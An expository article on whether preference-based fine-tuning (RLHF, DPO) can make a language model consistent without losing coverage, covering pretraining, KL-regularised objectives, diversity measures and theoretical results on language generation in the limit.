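# Broad training data and preference-based fine-tuning: can a language model be consistent without losing coverage?

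## How the two kinds of training work, and what consistency and coverage mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It produces text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first fit the model to a very large and varied body of text (pretraining), then adjust it on far smaller datasets until it works as an assistant (fine-tuning). Much of fine-tuning uses judgements that one output is better than another. The varied text gives the model coverage, and the judgements make its behaviour consistent. Whether developers can get that consistency without losing coverage is still disputed, partly because people use both words in several senses.

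### Pretraining

During pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a text and has to predict the next token. An optimiser then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training stages are all open to inspection. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then extended the models to long documents. For the version with 32 billion parameters, these stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Fine-tuning took about nine days, including some repeat runs with different settings. The 100 billion tokens deliberately included instructions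 and step-by-step reasoning, so a current base model has already been trained on some assistant-like text before fine-tuning begins.

Breadth matters in pretraining because fine-tuning uses much less data. To predict text from encyclopaedias, forum arguments, code and novels, a model has to learn the facts, writing styles and opinions in them, and later training can then select from these. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. In support, it reported that fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers was enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well.

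The hypothesis is probably too strong as first stated. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) argues that such tests mostly measure chat style, where cosmetic changes have a large effect, and leave out skills like mathematical reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the superficial part of what alignment adds and finds that it accounts for much of the effect, particularly in safety and detoxification, but not all of it.

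Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) give a sharper version in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They asked how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task if it can use the model's weights. With pretrained weights, programs could reach strong scores on mathematics, translation and instruction following, but some had to be megabytes or gigabytes long. With the fine-tuned model's weights, programs several orders of magnitude shorter were enough. All these lengths are upper bounds, because nobody can compute the shortest possible program. This evidence suggests that pretraining makes an ability available and later training makes it easy to access, which fits the picture of selection reasonably well. The experiments did not measure what fine-tuning makes harder to access.

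### Fine-tuning

A base model imitates its whole training corpus, including the mistakes and abuse in it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Likewise, it should recognise common programming mistakes and abuse without reproducing them. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an open family of models, states that 24.6% of the largest base model's outputs on a toxicity test were toxic, against 0.01% after fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes such behaviour to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

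Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first remedy. People, or a stronger model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those answers by the same next-token method as before, without using preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a limit of this method. It treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same sort of error, and it trains the model to give probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones. Meta's team had this problem. Their annotators' writing varied a good deal, the SFT model learned to produce the poor answers as well as the good ones, and it could not learn to write better than the best annotators.

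Comparing two answers is easier than writing one. Someone who couldn't write a decent sonnet can often tell which of two sonnets is better, and annotators who write very differently may still agree on the ranking. This is the main argument for preference-based fine-tuning. The method suits intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate," a phrase quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

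Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older form. Annotators compare answers from the model. Developers then fit a reward model, typically a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs a single number, to predict which answer the annotators would choose. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

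Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, so if A scores one point higher than B, it should win about 73% of the time. In the last step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained, used only about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Annotators still preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

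Left to itself, the last step has an unpleasant optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that if one output scores highest, the policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on that output, and this holds even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. So developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model from which the training starts. The full objective is to maximise

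expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(trained probability / reference probability) over the trained model's own outputs, and β sets the price. Stiennon and colleagues gave the penalty two jobs. It discourages collapse onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to the sort of text on which the reward model trained, since the scores mean little elsewhere.

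Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to compute a reward from the language model itself, as β times the log of the ratio between its probability for an answer and the reference model's. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives an ordinary classification loss on pairs of answers. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO needs two models in memory where RLHF needs four, and that standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF keeps generating new answers during training.

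The third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), resembles RLHF but uses no preferences. A program that checks the answer replaces the reward model. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3*. They gave their models 10 points for correctly solving a mathematics problem or meeting a checkable instruction, and nothing otherwise. They kept the KL penalty, but Olmo 3's RLVR stage runs without one, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

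Current models often go through all three. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. The preferences don't have to come from people. For the version that answers directly, a GPT model judged some of the pairs. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant therefore measures the combined effect of several methods, and if the assistant is narrower, the comparison alone cannot establish that preference training was the cause.

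### Consistency and coverage

Consistency here means that a model's outputs reliably fall within the set of acceptable ones. It differs from sample agreement, which is how similar a model's repeated answers to one prompt are. A model that incorrectly replies "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia has perfect sample agreement but zero consistency on that question. If a model offers ten different good opening lines for a short story, it is fully consistent even though its samples hardly agree.

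The literature does not always distinguish agreement between responses from correctness. Meta's team drew 25 responses to each of 10 factual and 10 creative prompts, at a range of temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Over successive rounds of RLHF, answers to factual prompts became more alike even at high temperature, while answers to creative prompts kept much more of their variety. *Llama 2* describes the model as learning to "consistently provide the same response" to factual prompts. This agreement is desirable only when the repeated response is correct, which cannot be determined from the overlap between samples.

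Suppose a prompt has ten acceptable answers, all equally good. The base model gives each of them 7% of the time and gives unacceptable answers the remaining 30%. Ideal selection would remove the unacceptable answers and raise each acceptable one to 10%, making the model consistent while keeping its coverage. Diversity collapse would also make the model consistent, but it would lose coverage because the model would give one of the ten answers nearly 100% of the time.

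The KL penalty, however, differs between the two outcomes. With the base model as reference, and in natural logarithms, the penalty is log(10/7), or about 0.36, for the even spread and log(100/7), or about 2.66, for the single answer. Which outcome training approaches depends on the rewards as well as the penalty, because the exact optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential function of its reward.

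"Coverage" itself has three senses, and a model can keep it in one while losing it in another:

- What the model can produce at all. Proofs about language generation use a strict version of this, in which every unseen valid string must remain possible. For real models the strict version is nearly empty, because they give almost every string some tiny probability. If the collapsed model above puts 99.9% on its favourite answer and divides the rest equally among the other nine, each of the nine still turns up about once in 9,000 tries. No user will see them.
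- How the model shares probability among acceptable outputs. The even spread and the collapse differ mainly in this respect, and most studies of "diversity" measure it.
- Which abilities survive. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse than GPT-3 at some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and called the loss an "alignment tax". Xiao and colleagues use the same term for a loss relative to the SFT model, so two reported taxes may have different starting points.

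### Measures of variety

Entropy is the oldest measure. For answers with probabilities p it is −Σ p log p, and its exponential gives an effective number of answers, which is exactly 10 for the even spread in the made-up case and close to 1 after collapse. But entropy doesn't measure quality. If the base model's 30% of bad output is spread over thirty answers at 1% each, its effective number is about 26. Ideal selection then cuts measured variety by more than half without removing any acceptable answers, so a fall in entropy after fine-tuning is not by itself evidence of lost coverage.

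Entropy over exact strings also counts two wordings of the same idea as different answers. Embedding distance is one way to avoid this. An encoder turns each sampled answer into a vector that reflects its meaning, and the measure is the average cosine distance between pairs of vectors, from 0 for identical meanings to about 1 for unrelated ones. Karouzos and colleagues compute it on 16 answers per prompt with the SBERT encoder.

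The Vendi score combines the two ideas. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it from a table of similarities between all pairs of samples. The table is rescaled so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy when they are treated as probabilities. It runs from 1, when all n samples are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). A score of 3 means that the sample is as varied as three completely dissimilar items. The score also depends on the number of samples. Sixteen draws from the even spread contain only about eight different answers on average, so their score will fall short of ten even though the model has lost no coverage.

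The last measure, pass@k, applies where someone can check answers. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which for independent attempts with success rate p equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The base model in the made-up case scores 70% with one attempt and 97% with three. Pass@k measures reliability when k is 1, and comes closer to measuring whether the model can produce a correct answer at all as k grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every Olmo 3 model that Karouzos and colleagues tested solved 94–97% of problems within 16 attempts, but on individual attempts the reasoning model was right 93% of the time and the base model 56%. Fine-tuning had made the model more reliable on each attempt but had hardly changed the share of problems it could solve within 16. Pass@k cannot detect a collapse onto one good answer, because it only requires one attempt to be correct.

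## What proofs say about valid output with full coverage

In the made-up case with ten good answers, ideal selection was easy to describe because someone already knew which answers were good. A model in pretraining has no such list and has to generalise from examples of acceptable text. Theorists have studied how well any learner could do this, even with unlimited computing power.

### Generation in the limit

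*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes the task as a game between an adversary and an algorithm. Both know a list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly chooses one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must output a string it has not yet seen. It generates in the limit if, from some finite step onwards, all its outputs belong to K. Nobody tells the algorithm when it has reached that step. K represents everything valid, so any output outside K counts as a hallucination.

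Their main theorem is that a single algorithm can do this for every countable list of languages, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because a similar task, called identification in the limit, is usually impossible. In that task, which Gold studied in the 1960s, a learner must eventually name K from the same stream of examples. Angluin later worked out exactly which lists allow this, and few infinite ones do. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* that even the regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise, do not meet her condition.

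A small example shows why the two tasks differ. Suppose the target is either the set of all integers or, for some i, the set of all integers from −i upwards. Every candidate contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, so printing unseen positive integers is always valid. Printing −50 is valid if the target is all the integers, but invalid if the target starts at −3. No finite set of valid examples can identify the target. If the lowest example so far is −3, the target could start at −3, −4 or −1,000, or it could be all the integers.

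A generator can fail badly if it always uses the first candidate on the list that contains all the examples so far. If "all integers" is first, no valid example will ever contradict it, and the generator may keep printing −50 forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids the trap by favoring smaller candidates. They call a candidate critical if it contains every example so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. At each step, the algorithm looks a little further down the list and generates from the last critical candidate it has found. K eventually becomes critical and stays so. Any critical candidate after K is then a subset of K, so its strings are valid. In the integer example, with "all integers" first, the algorithm settles on the smallest candidate that contains the examples. After that, it never outputs an integer below the lowest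 one shown, or below zero if it has seen no negatives.

The outputs are then valid but may be very narrow. If the target is all the integers, the algorithm excludes infinitely many valid negative integers at every moment. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed this and left open whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

### Why full breadth would amount to identification

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, gave a mostly negative answer. In their main setting, the examples are n independent random draws from a distribution that gives positive probability to every string in K and to nothing else. The trained generator is itself a probability distribution, and its support is the set of strings it can output with positive probability. They define the two goals as follows:

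- Consistency: as n grows, the probability goes to zero that the support contains anything outside K or any string from the training data.
- Breadth: as n grows, the probability goes to one that the support contains every string in K that was not in the training data.

A generator with both properties eventually has a support equal to the part of K that is not in the training data. The ban on repeating training data only rules out trivial solutions, and the results on breadth hold without it. Consistency here is much stricter than everyday reliability, because a generator is inconsistent if it gives even one invalid string a tiny probability.

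Their theorem shows that for any countable collection of languages that is not identifiable in the limit, no generating algorithm in a large class achieves both consistency and breadth, however slowly it learns. If breadth is not required, consistency is possible for every countable collection, and the probability of error falls exponentially with the number of examples. For identifiable collections, an algorithm can achieve both at a nearly exponential rate.

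An algorithm belongs to the class if some procedure can take any of its generators and any string, and decide whether the generator could ever output that string. Language models meet this condition because one can go through the string token by token and check that each token has a non-zero probability given the ones before it. This also works with top-k and top-p sampling, which cut off the least likely tokens, and for models that call other programs, provided that the computation for each token always finishes.

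The proof turns a broad, consistent generator into an identifier. If the generator's support is exactly the unseen part of K, a string belongs to K exactly when the generator could output it or it was in the training data, so the check can determine membership in K for any string. The learner can therefore label the first n strings of the domain as valid or invalid and guess the first candidate on the list that matches all the labels. Every wrong candidate ahead of K differs from K on some string. Once n is large enough to include those strings, the guess is right and remains right. But the collection was not identifiable, so such a generator cannot exist.

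A more direct argument uses the integers and needs no restriction on the generator. Suppose some algorithm always reached consistency and breadth. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator's support is exactly the rest of the non-negative integers. This must happen because the target might be the non-negative integers. The adversary then shows −1, followed by more positive integers, until the support is exactly the rest of the integers from −1 upwards. It then does the same with −2, and so on forever. This eventually reveals every integer, so the target was all the integers. But the generator's support omitted infinitely many of them at the end of every stage, which contradicts the assumption. Allowing the generator to omit finitely many valid strings would therefore not help.

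Later work removed the restriction on the class of generators. According to an update in Kalavasis and colleagues' paper, Charikar and Pabbaraju, whose work includes *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), first constructed a collection for which no generator can achieve both valid output and full coverage. They and, independently, Kalavasis and colleagues, in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), then extended the result to all collections that violate a variant of Angluin's condition. The original condition requires every language in the collection to have a "tell-tale", a finite subset that no smaller language in the collection also contains. The set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers is also contained in a candidate that starts at that set's lowest member.

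### What negative examples add

A learner that also sees invalid strings, labelled as such, can correct a guess that is too broad. In the integer example, it can start by assuming that the target is all the integers. If the target actually starts at −3, the learner will eventually see −4 labelled invalid and −3 labelled valid, which together identify the target. If the target is all the integers, no integer is ever labelled invalid and the assumption is correct. No finite set of labels can prove this, but the learner doesn't need proof. It only needs labels that would eventually correct the assumption if it were wrong, and valid examples alone could not do that.

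Gold showed that this works for every countable collection, using the rule from the proof above, which guesses the first candidate that agrees with all the labels. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with random labelled examples the probability of a wrong guess falls exponentially. A correct guess is enough for broad output. The generator picks a random position in a list of all possible strings, where every position has some chance of being picked. It outputs the string there if it belongs to the guessed language, and otherwise picks again. This can produce every valid string and no invalid ones, so consistency and breadth are achievable together for every countable collection.

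They conclude from this that feedback after pretraining may be crucial for reducing hallucination while limiting mode collapse, because it "encodes negative examples". If so, preference-based fine-tuning would permit full coverage, even though it has a reputation for reducing coverage.

### Human preferences as negative examples

Applying the theorem to RLHF or DPO is a large step, because preference data look quite different from the data the theorem assumes. It assumes that every string in the domain, valid or invalid, has some chance of appearing, and that its label is always correct.

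An annotator's preference for answer A over answer B doesn't show whether either is valid, since both may be valid, or neither. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding 100 to every reward leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the fitted rewards contain no fixed threshold between valid and invalid answers. Comparisons with an answer already known to be valid could establish one if annotators cared only about validity, but they also care about tone, length and detail.

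Systematic labelling errors are a much bigger obstacle than independent ones. Gold's rule discards a candidate after a single contradiction, so one wrong label could permanently eliminate K. If errors are independent, a more careful learner could wait for repeated labels on the same string and go with the majority. But annotators who cannot recognise a fluent falsehood will approve it every time, and more labels will only make the learner more confident that it is valid.

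The amount of feedback matters too. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, a later paper with the same main title as the original, let the algorithm ask whether particular strings belong to K. They prove that finitely many such questions add nothing to which collections an algorithm can generate from, while infinitely many let it generate from strictly more collections and even identify the target in any countable collection. In the integer example, a learner could ask about every integer down to −1,000 and be told each time that it is valid. The target could still be all the integers or start anywhere from −1,000 down, so the learner would face the same problem as before. Real preference datasets are finite and fairly small.

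The difference that matters most for coverage is that annotators usually judge only what some model has produced, while in the theorem labels also arrive for strings the generator would never output. If a model has narrowed its output to positive integers, its annotators will never see −7, so they can't mark it as valid. Feedback on a model's own outputs can show which of them to drop, but it carries little information about the valid ones the model has stopped producing. Preserving those requires something else, such as the KL penalty or answers from other models.

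The algorithm in the positive result first uses labels to find K and then samples from all of it. Preference-based fine-tuning instead uses feedback to move probability towards answers that score well. So the theorem gives a good reason to think that negative information is valuable, but only weak support for the claim that preference-based fine-tuning preserves coverage.

An older experiment, *FLAME* (2024), tested the practical version. Lin, Gao and colleagues observed that ordinary fine-tuning often made a model state more falsehoods. They attributed this to supervised fine-tuning on facts new to the model and to rewards that favoured long, detailed answers. Their remedy included DPO on pairs chosen for factual accuracy, with the less accurate answer serving as a kind of negative example. The model became more factual and still followed instructions well, but they did not measure how much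 of the range of valid answers it kept.

A 2025 successor from Meta, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* by Chen and colleagues, addresses the trade-off more directly. When they used factual precision alone as the reward in online reinforcement learning, the model learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers. The generator that prints only positive integers similarly avoids errors by saying less. Chen and colleagues then added rewards for detail and relevance, and the resulting model hallucinated less while giving more detail. This improvement is in the detail within one answer, so it may be little evidence about variety across many answers.

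### How much coverage is possible without negative examples

Breadth is an all-or-nothing requirement on what a generator could output at a given moment. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, instead measure how much of K an algorithm outputs over the whole game. They rank the strings of K, take the first N, and compute the share of them that the algorithm ever outputs. The lower density is the lowest value that this share keeps coming close to as N grows.

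*Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a density of zero with a generator that prints only unseen powers of 10 when the target is all positive integers. Its output is always valid but covers almost none of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm can also have a density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei first found an algorithm that guarantees a density of 1/8 for every countable collection, and have since raised this to 1/2, the best possible.

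The integers show how this fits with the impossibility theorem. Suppose a generator always prints the unseen safe integer closest to zero, where safe means non-negative or above the lowest example so far. If the target is all the integers, the generator rules out infinitely many valid integers at any moment. But the adversary has to keep showing lower integers, and each new lowest example makes the integers above it safe to print.

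Such a generator never makes an error, and its density is at least 1/4. The adversary can keep the density from going higher. It shows non-negative integers up to some large R, and the generator prints about half of the integers in that range. The adversary then shows −1 to −R in order, so that no gap ever opens. Of the roughly 2R integers within distance R of zero, the generator has printed about R/2, or about 1/4.

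To reach 1/2, Cai and colleagues' algorithm has to risk invalid output. It considers only the first few candidates on the list, and adds more only after its current guess has gone unchallenged for an exponentially long time. If "all integers" is first on the list, the algorithm prints negative integers below the lowest example until it considers the candidate that starts at that example. If the target is one of the smaller sets, some of those outputs will be invalid, but only finitely many.

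The figure of 1/2 arises because even an algorithm that knows K can output only one string for each string the adversary shows, so the adversary can get to half of the valid strings first. It does not mean that half of the valid strings are out of reach. An algorithm allowed C outputs per example has a ceiling of C/(C+1). Cai and colleagues show that randomisation raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary cannot react to the algorithm's outputs. Incomplete data is the real limit on coverage. When the examples come from a subset with density α in K, Kleinberg and Wei guarantee only α/2.

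A generator can also have good overall density and still leave large local gaps. In the walk from −1 to −R, the cautious generator printed none of those R integers, and the adversary can repeat this with ever longer runs. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, call such a region a sparse hole. They have in mind a model that covers most strings but neglects certain topics, styles or combinations of attributes. Under their stricter measure, lower Banach density, a generator must cover a minimum share of every sufficiently large region.

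By this standard, no positive level of coverage can be guaranteed for every collection. When the strings lie along a line, the best achievable value depends on the collection and can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and one generator can achieve it for every target in the collection. For the integer collection the best value is 1/2, so the cautious generator covers less than it could. When the strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as they do when a model represents text by vectors, a generator with the best possible coverage for one target may have to fall short of the best for another. Its designer must then decide which targets to favour.

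All these algorithms remember every example, whereas a trained model retains only part of its training data. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues studied learners with less memory, which output a whole set of strings at each step. They measured density as the share of K in the sets to which the learner keeps returning. Even a learner with no memory of earlier examples can generate validly for every countable collection, provided that each example appears only finitely often. However, it cannot guarantee any positive density for countable collections in general.

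For a finite collection of five languages, a learner without memory is guaranteed a density of 1/6. Remembering the most recent examples, however many, does not improve this, because the adversary can pad the stream with uninformative ones. If the learner can choose which examples to remember, one raises the guarantee to 1/3, two raise it to 1/2, and three are enough for full density. At least in this model, coverage depends on keeping the few examples that distinguish one candidate language from another.

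### When some hallucination is necessary

The density results put no limit on how long a generator can take to output a valid string. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) add deadlines in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*. The string ranked i in the target counts only if the generator outputs it by time D(i), where D can be any function. They found a collection for which every generator that eventually stops making errors has a timely density of zero, no matter how late the deadlines are.

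The difficulty arises when sparse languages are nested inside a dense one. For example, for each j there is a set containing the powers of 10 and all the integers from 1 to j. Each set is a vanishing fraction of the positive integers, but together the sets for all j cover every positive integer. The adversary can show examples that fit one of these sets for any length of time. An error-free generator must stay inside that set, because it might be the target, so it misses the deadlines for integers outside it. The adversary then repeats this with a slightly larger j.

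A generator that must eventually stop making errors can lose all its timely coverage, while one allowed to make errors at a shrinking rate can keep as much as any generator could. Ganju and colleagues give a randomised algorithm that reaches a timely density of 1/2 with a hallucination rate that tends to zero, as long as deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank. The rate must not fall too quickly. For example, if the string ranked i is due by time i², the rate has to fall more slowly than 1/√t. After a million outputs, 1/√t is one in a thousand, though this number is only an illustration, because the result ignores constant factors.

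Kalai and Vempala derived a different lower limit on hallucination, and theirs applies to rates from the start. As Kalavasis and colleagues summarise it, under certain assumptions about the facts and the training distribution,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen only once − miscalibration − 1/√n

where n is the number of training examples. A model is calibrated if, roughly, the strings to which it gives probability p really make up a fraction p of the true distribution. Suppose that a fifth of the facts appear only once in a million training examples. A perfectly calibrated model must then hallucinate at least 19.9% of the time. The intuition is that a model cannot reliably tell a fact it has seen once from a plausible fact it has never seen.

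Fine-tuning can lower this bound, because the bound falls as miscalibration rises. A developer can train the model to avoid the sort of claim it often gets wrong, which moves it away from the distribution of its training data. That may well be worthwhile, but the model will also make fewer true claims of that sort.

A later paper from OpenAI, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), links the error rate of generation to the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. If a model can't tell valid statements from invalid ones, it will also generate invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations then persist through fine-tuning because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. A model that admits ignorance can avoid many of these errors, but it loses some coverage because it also gives up the guesses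 that would have been correct. Since many of those would have been correct only by luck, most users would probably accept the loss.

### From infinite sets to trained models

The impossibility theorem holds however large the model is and however long it trains, because valid examples alone do not, in general, contain enough information for a learner to tell valid output from invalid output. This limit is a good reason to look for other kinds of data, such as corrections, checked answers and reliable labels.

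The theorem is much less informative about amounts, because an invalid string with a probability of one in a trillion violates consistency just as much as one that appears every day. An ordinary language model rules out almost nothing, so it has breadth in the formal sense and lacks consistency, both before and after fine-tuning. A developer would rather know how much of the valid probability a model must lose to keep its hallucination rate below, say, 1%. Kalavasis and colleagues list a version of this question as an open problem. They also cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li with small models and artificial grammars as a sign that imperfect consistency and imperfect breadth can coexist.

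The proofs also depend on the language being infinite. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum output length can produce only finitely many strings, and Gold showed that a learner can always identify a finite language by waiting until it has seen all of it. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to real models. In practice, though, a learner can't see every string, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different outputs of 100 tokens, and no training set will ever contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

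The basic game also assumes that every example is valid, whereas web text contains many falsehoods. Bai and colleagues found collections, possibly uncountable ones, for which a single invalid string among the examples makes generation in the limit impossible. On the other hand, web text includes fact-checks, marked homework and people correcting each other, which work as rough negative examples. Pretraining therefore doesn't meet the theorem's requirement of purely positive examples, and nobody has worked out how much difference this makes.

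Finally, the proofs do not explain the diversity collapse that researchers measure after fine-tuning. They concern valid strings that a learner cannot safely tell apart from invalid ones, like −50 in the integer example. A fine-tuned model may also stop giving answers that the base model gave often and that any annotator would have accepted. A lack of negative examples does not force this loss, so the cause must lie in how the model is trained.

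## What the preference objective does to a broad distribution

The training objective itself may explain why fine-tuned models stop giving good answers they used to give often. RLHF and DPO share an objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, that has an exact solution. The solution suppresses bad answers and keeps equally rewarded good answers in their original proportions, but it magnifies every difference in reward among the good answers. At the settings developers commonly use, a small difference can give one answer nearly all the probability.

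### The exact optimum

For a single prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Now define a new distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, puts this into the objective and obtains

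expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change β log Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal trained model is therefore π*.

Z cancels when one compares two answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on the resulting formula:

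log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

If A and B have the same reward, the last term is zero and their ratio is the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. If their rewards differ, the ratio changes by a factor of exp(gap/β).

In the made-up case from earlier, the reference model gives ten good answers a probability of 7% each and unacceptable answers the other 30%. If good answers get a reward of 1 and unacceptable ones 0, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the weight of every good answer by e^10, or about 22,000. The good answers end up with 99.998% of the probability, still divided equally among them. This is almost exactly the selection a developer would want, and lowering β further brings it even closer.

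Now raise the reward of one good answer from 1 to 1.2. At β = 0.1 its share becomes about 45%, and at β = 0.02 it becomes 99.96%. The whole range looks like this:

| β | All unacceptable answers | The favoured answer | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 10% | 8.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 20% | 8.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 45% | 6.1% |
| 0.02 | practically 0 | 99.96% | 0.005% |

At β = 0.25, the model is more than 99% consistent and still uses all ten answers. Lowering β to 0.02 removes the remaining bad output, about 0.7% of the total, but also nearly all the variety. So the loss of variety comes from the small reward gap among the good answers and is not needed to remove the bad ones. But developers cannot adjust for the two gaps separately, because one β applies to both. They can get consistency with good coverage if good answers differ much less in reward from each other than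 from bad ones. In this example, the gap between good and bad answers is five times the gap among good answers. That ratio may well be smaller for open-ended prompts.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. At that value, if two answers were equally likely before fine-tuning and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the better one becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, so in practice the model gives only the better answer.

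### Divided raters

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that annotators choose the favoured answer 55% of the time, which is close to indifference. Yet at β = 0.02 the optimal policy gives that answer a probability of 99.96%.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the general result for two answers. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, its optimal probability is proportional to

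π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

This follows from the formula for ratios. To predict that raters split p to 1 − p between two answers, the reward model must give them rewards that differ by log(p/(1 − p)). Dividing that difference by β and taking the exponential raises the odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, the odds are 4 to 1, and at β = 0.1 they become 4^10, or about a million to one. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

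The motivating example in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) is a question about the best way to reduce income inequality. In an imagined survey, 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the rewards reproduce these proportions and the reference model gives the four answers equal probability, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the probability, even though 45% of respondents chose another answer. The paper calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and traces it to the KL-regularised objective.

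The same arithmetic applies to word choices that nobody has a stake in. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms, where a rater has no strong preference for either. Training would preserve an exact tie, but exact ties are rare. If raters choose one synonym 51% of the time, the optimal policy uses it about 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

With β = 1 and an even reference model, the outputs would match the raters' proportions exactly. This is fair to the minority but may leave the model unreliable. In the ten-answer case, 13% of the output is unacceptable at β = 1, because raters prefer a good answer to a bad one 73% of the time, which implies a fairly small reward gap.

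Amplifying the majority can also be right. If 63% of raters pick the correct answer out of two and the rest misread the question, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives the correct answer about 99.5% of the time, much as a vote among many unreliable judges can be more reliable than any one judge. This may matter a good deal in practice, because Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they trained on, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. Consistent with this, their models performed best somewhere between the standard objective and proportional representation.

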